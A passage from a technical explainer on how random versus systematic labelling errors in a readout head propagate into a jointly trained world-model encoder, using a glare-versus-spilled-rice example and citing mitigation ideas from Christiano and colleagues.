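Correcting the labels doesn't undo this. A new readout on the jointly trained latents can still work if glare and rice remain distinguishable in them. If the encoder has merged them, engineers have to retrain the world model.

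Random labelling errors do less damage than systematic ones. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the best outputs are 0.05 for clean frames and 0.95 for spills. The encoder can't learn a general distinction that predicts which labels are wrong, though a large network may memorise individual errors. This fits Zhu and colleagues' results, on which random errors in the bounding boxes had a small effect.

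There is less evidence about systematic mistakes in world models, and the glare example follows from the gradients, not from an experiment. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* reports that planning success dropped after the researchers added reward and value heads whose targets used the wrong coordinates. This result is suggestive at most, because correct targets might also have reduced success.

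To limit the effect of labelling mistakes on a reporter, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and finding and rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. With a joint head, leaving doubtful frames out of the head loss also prevents them from sending head gradient into the encoder.
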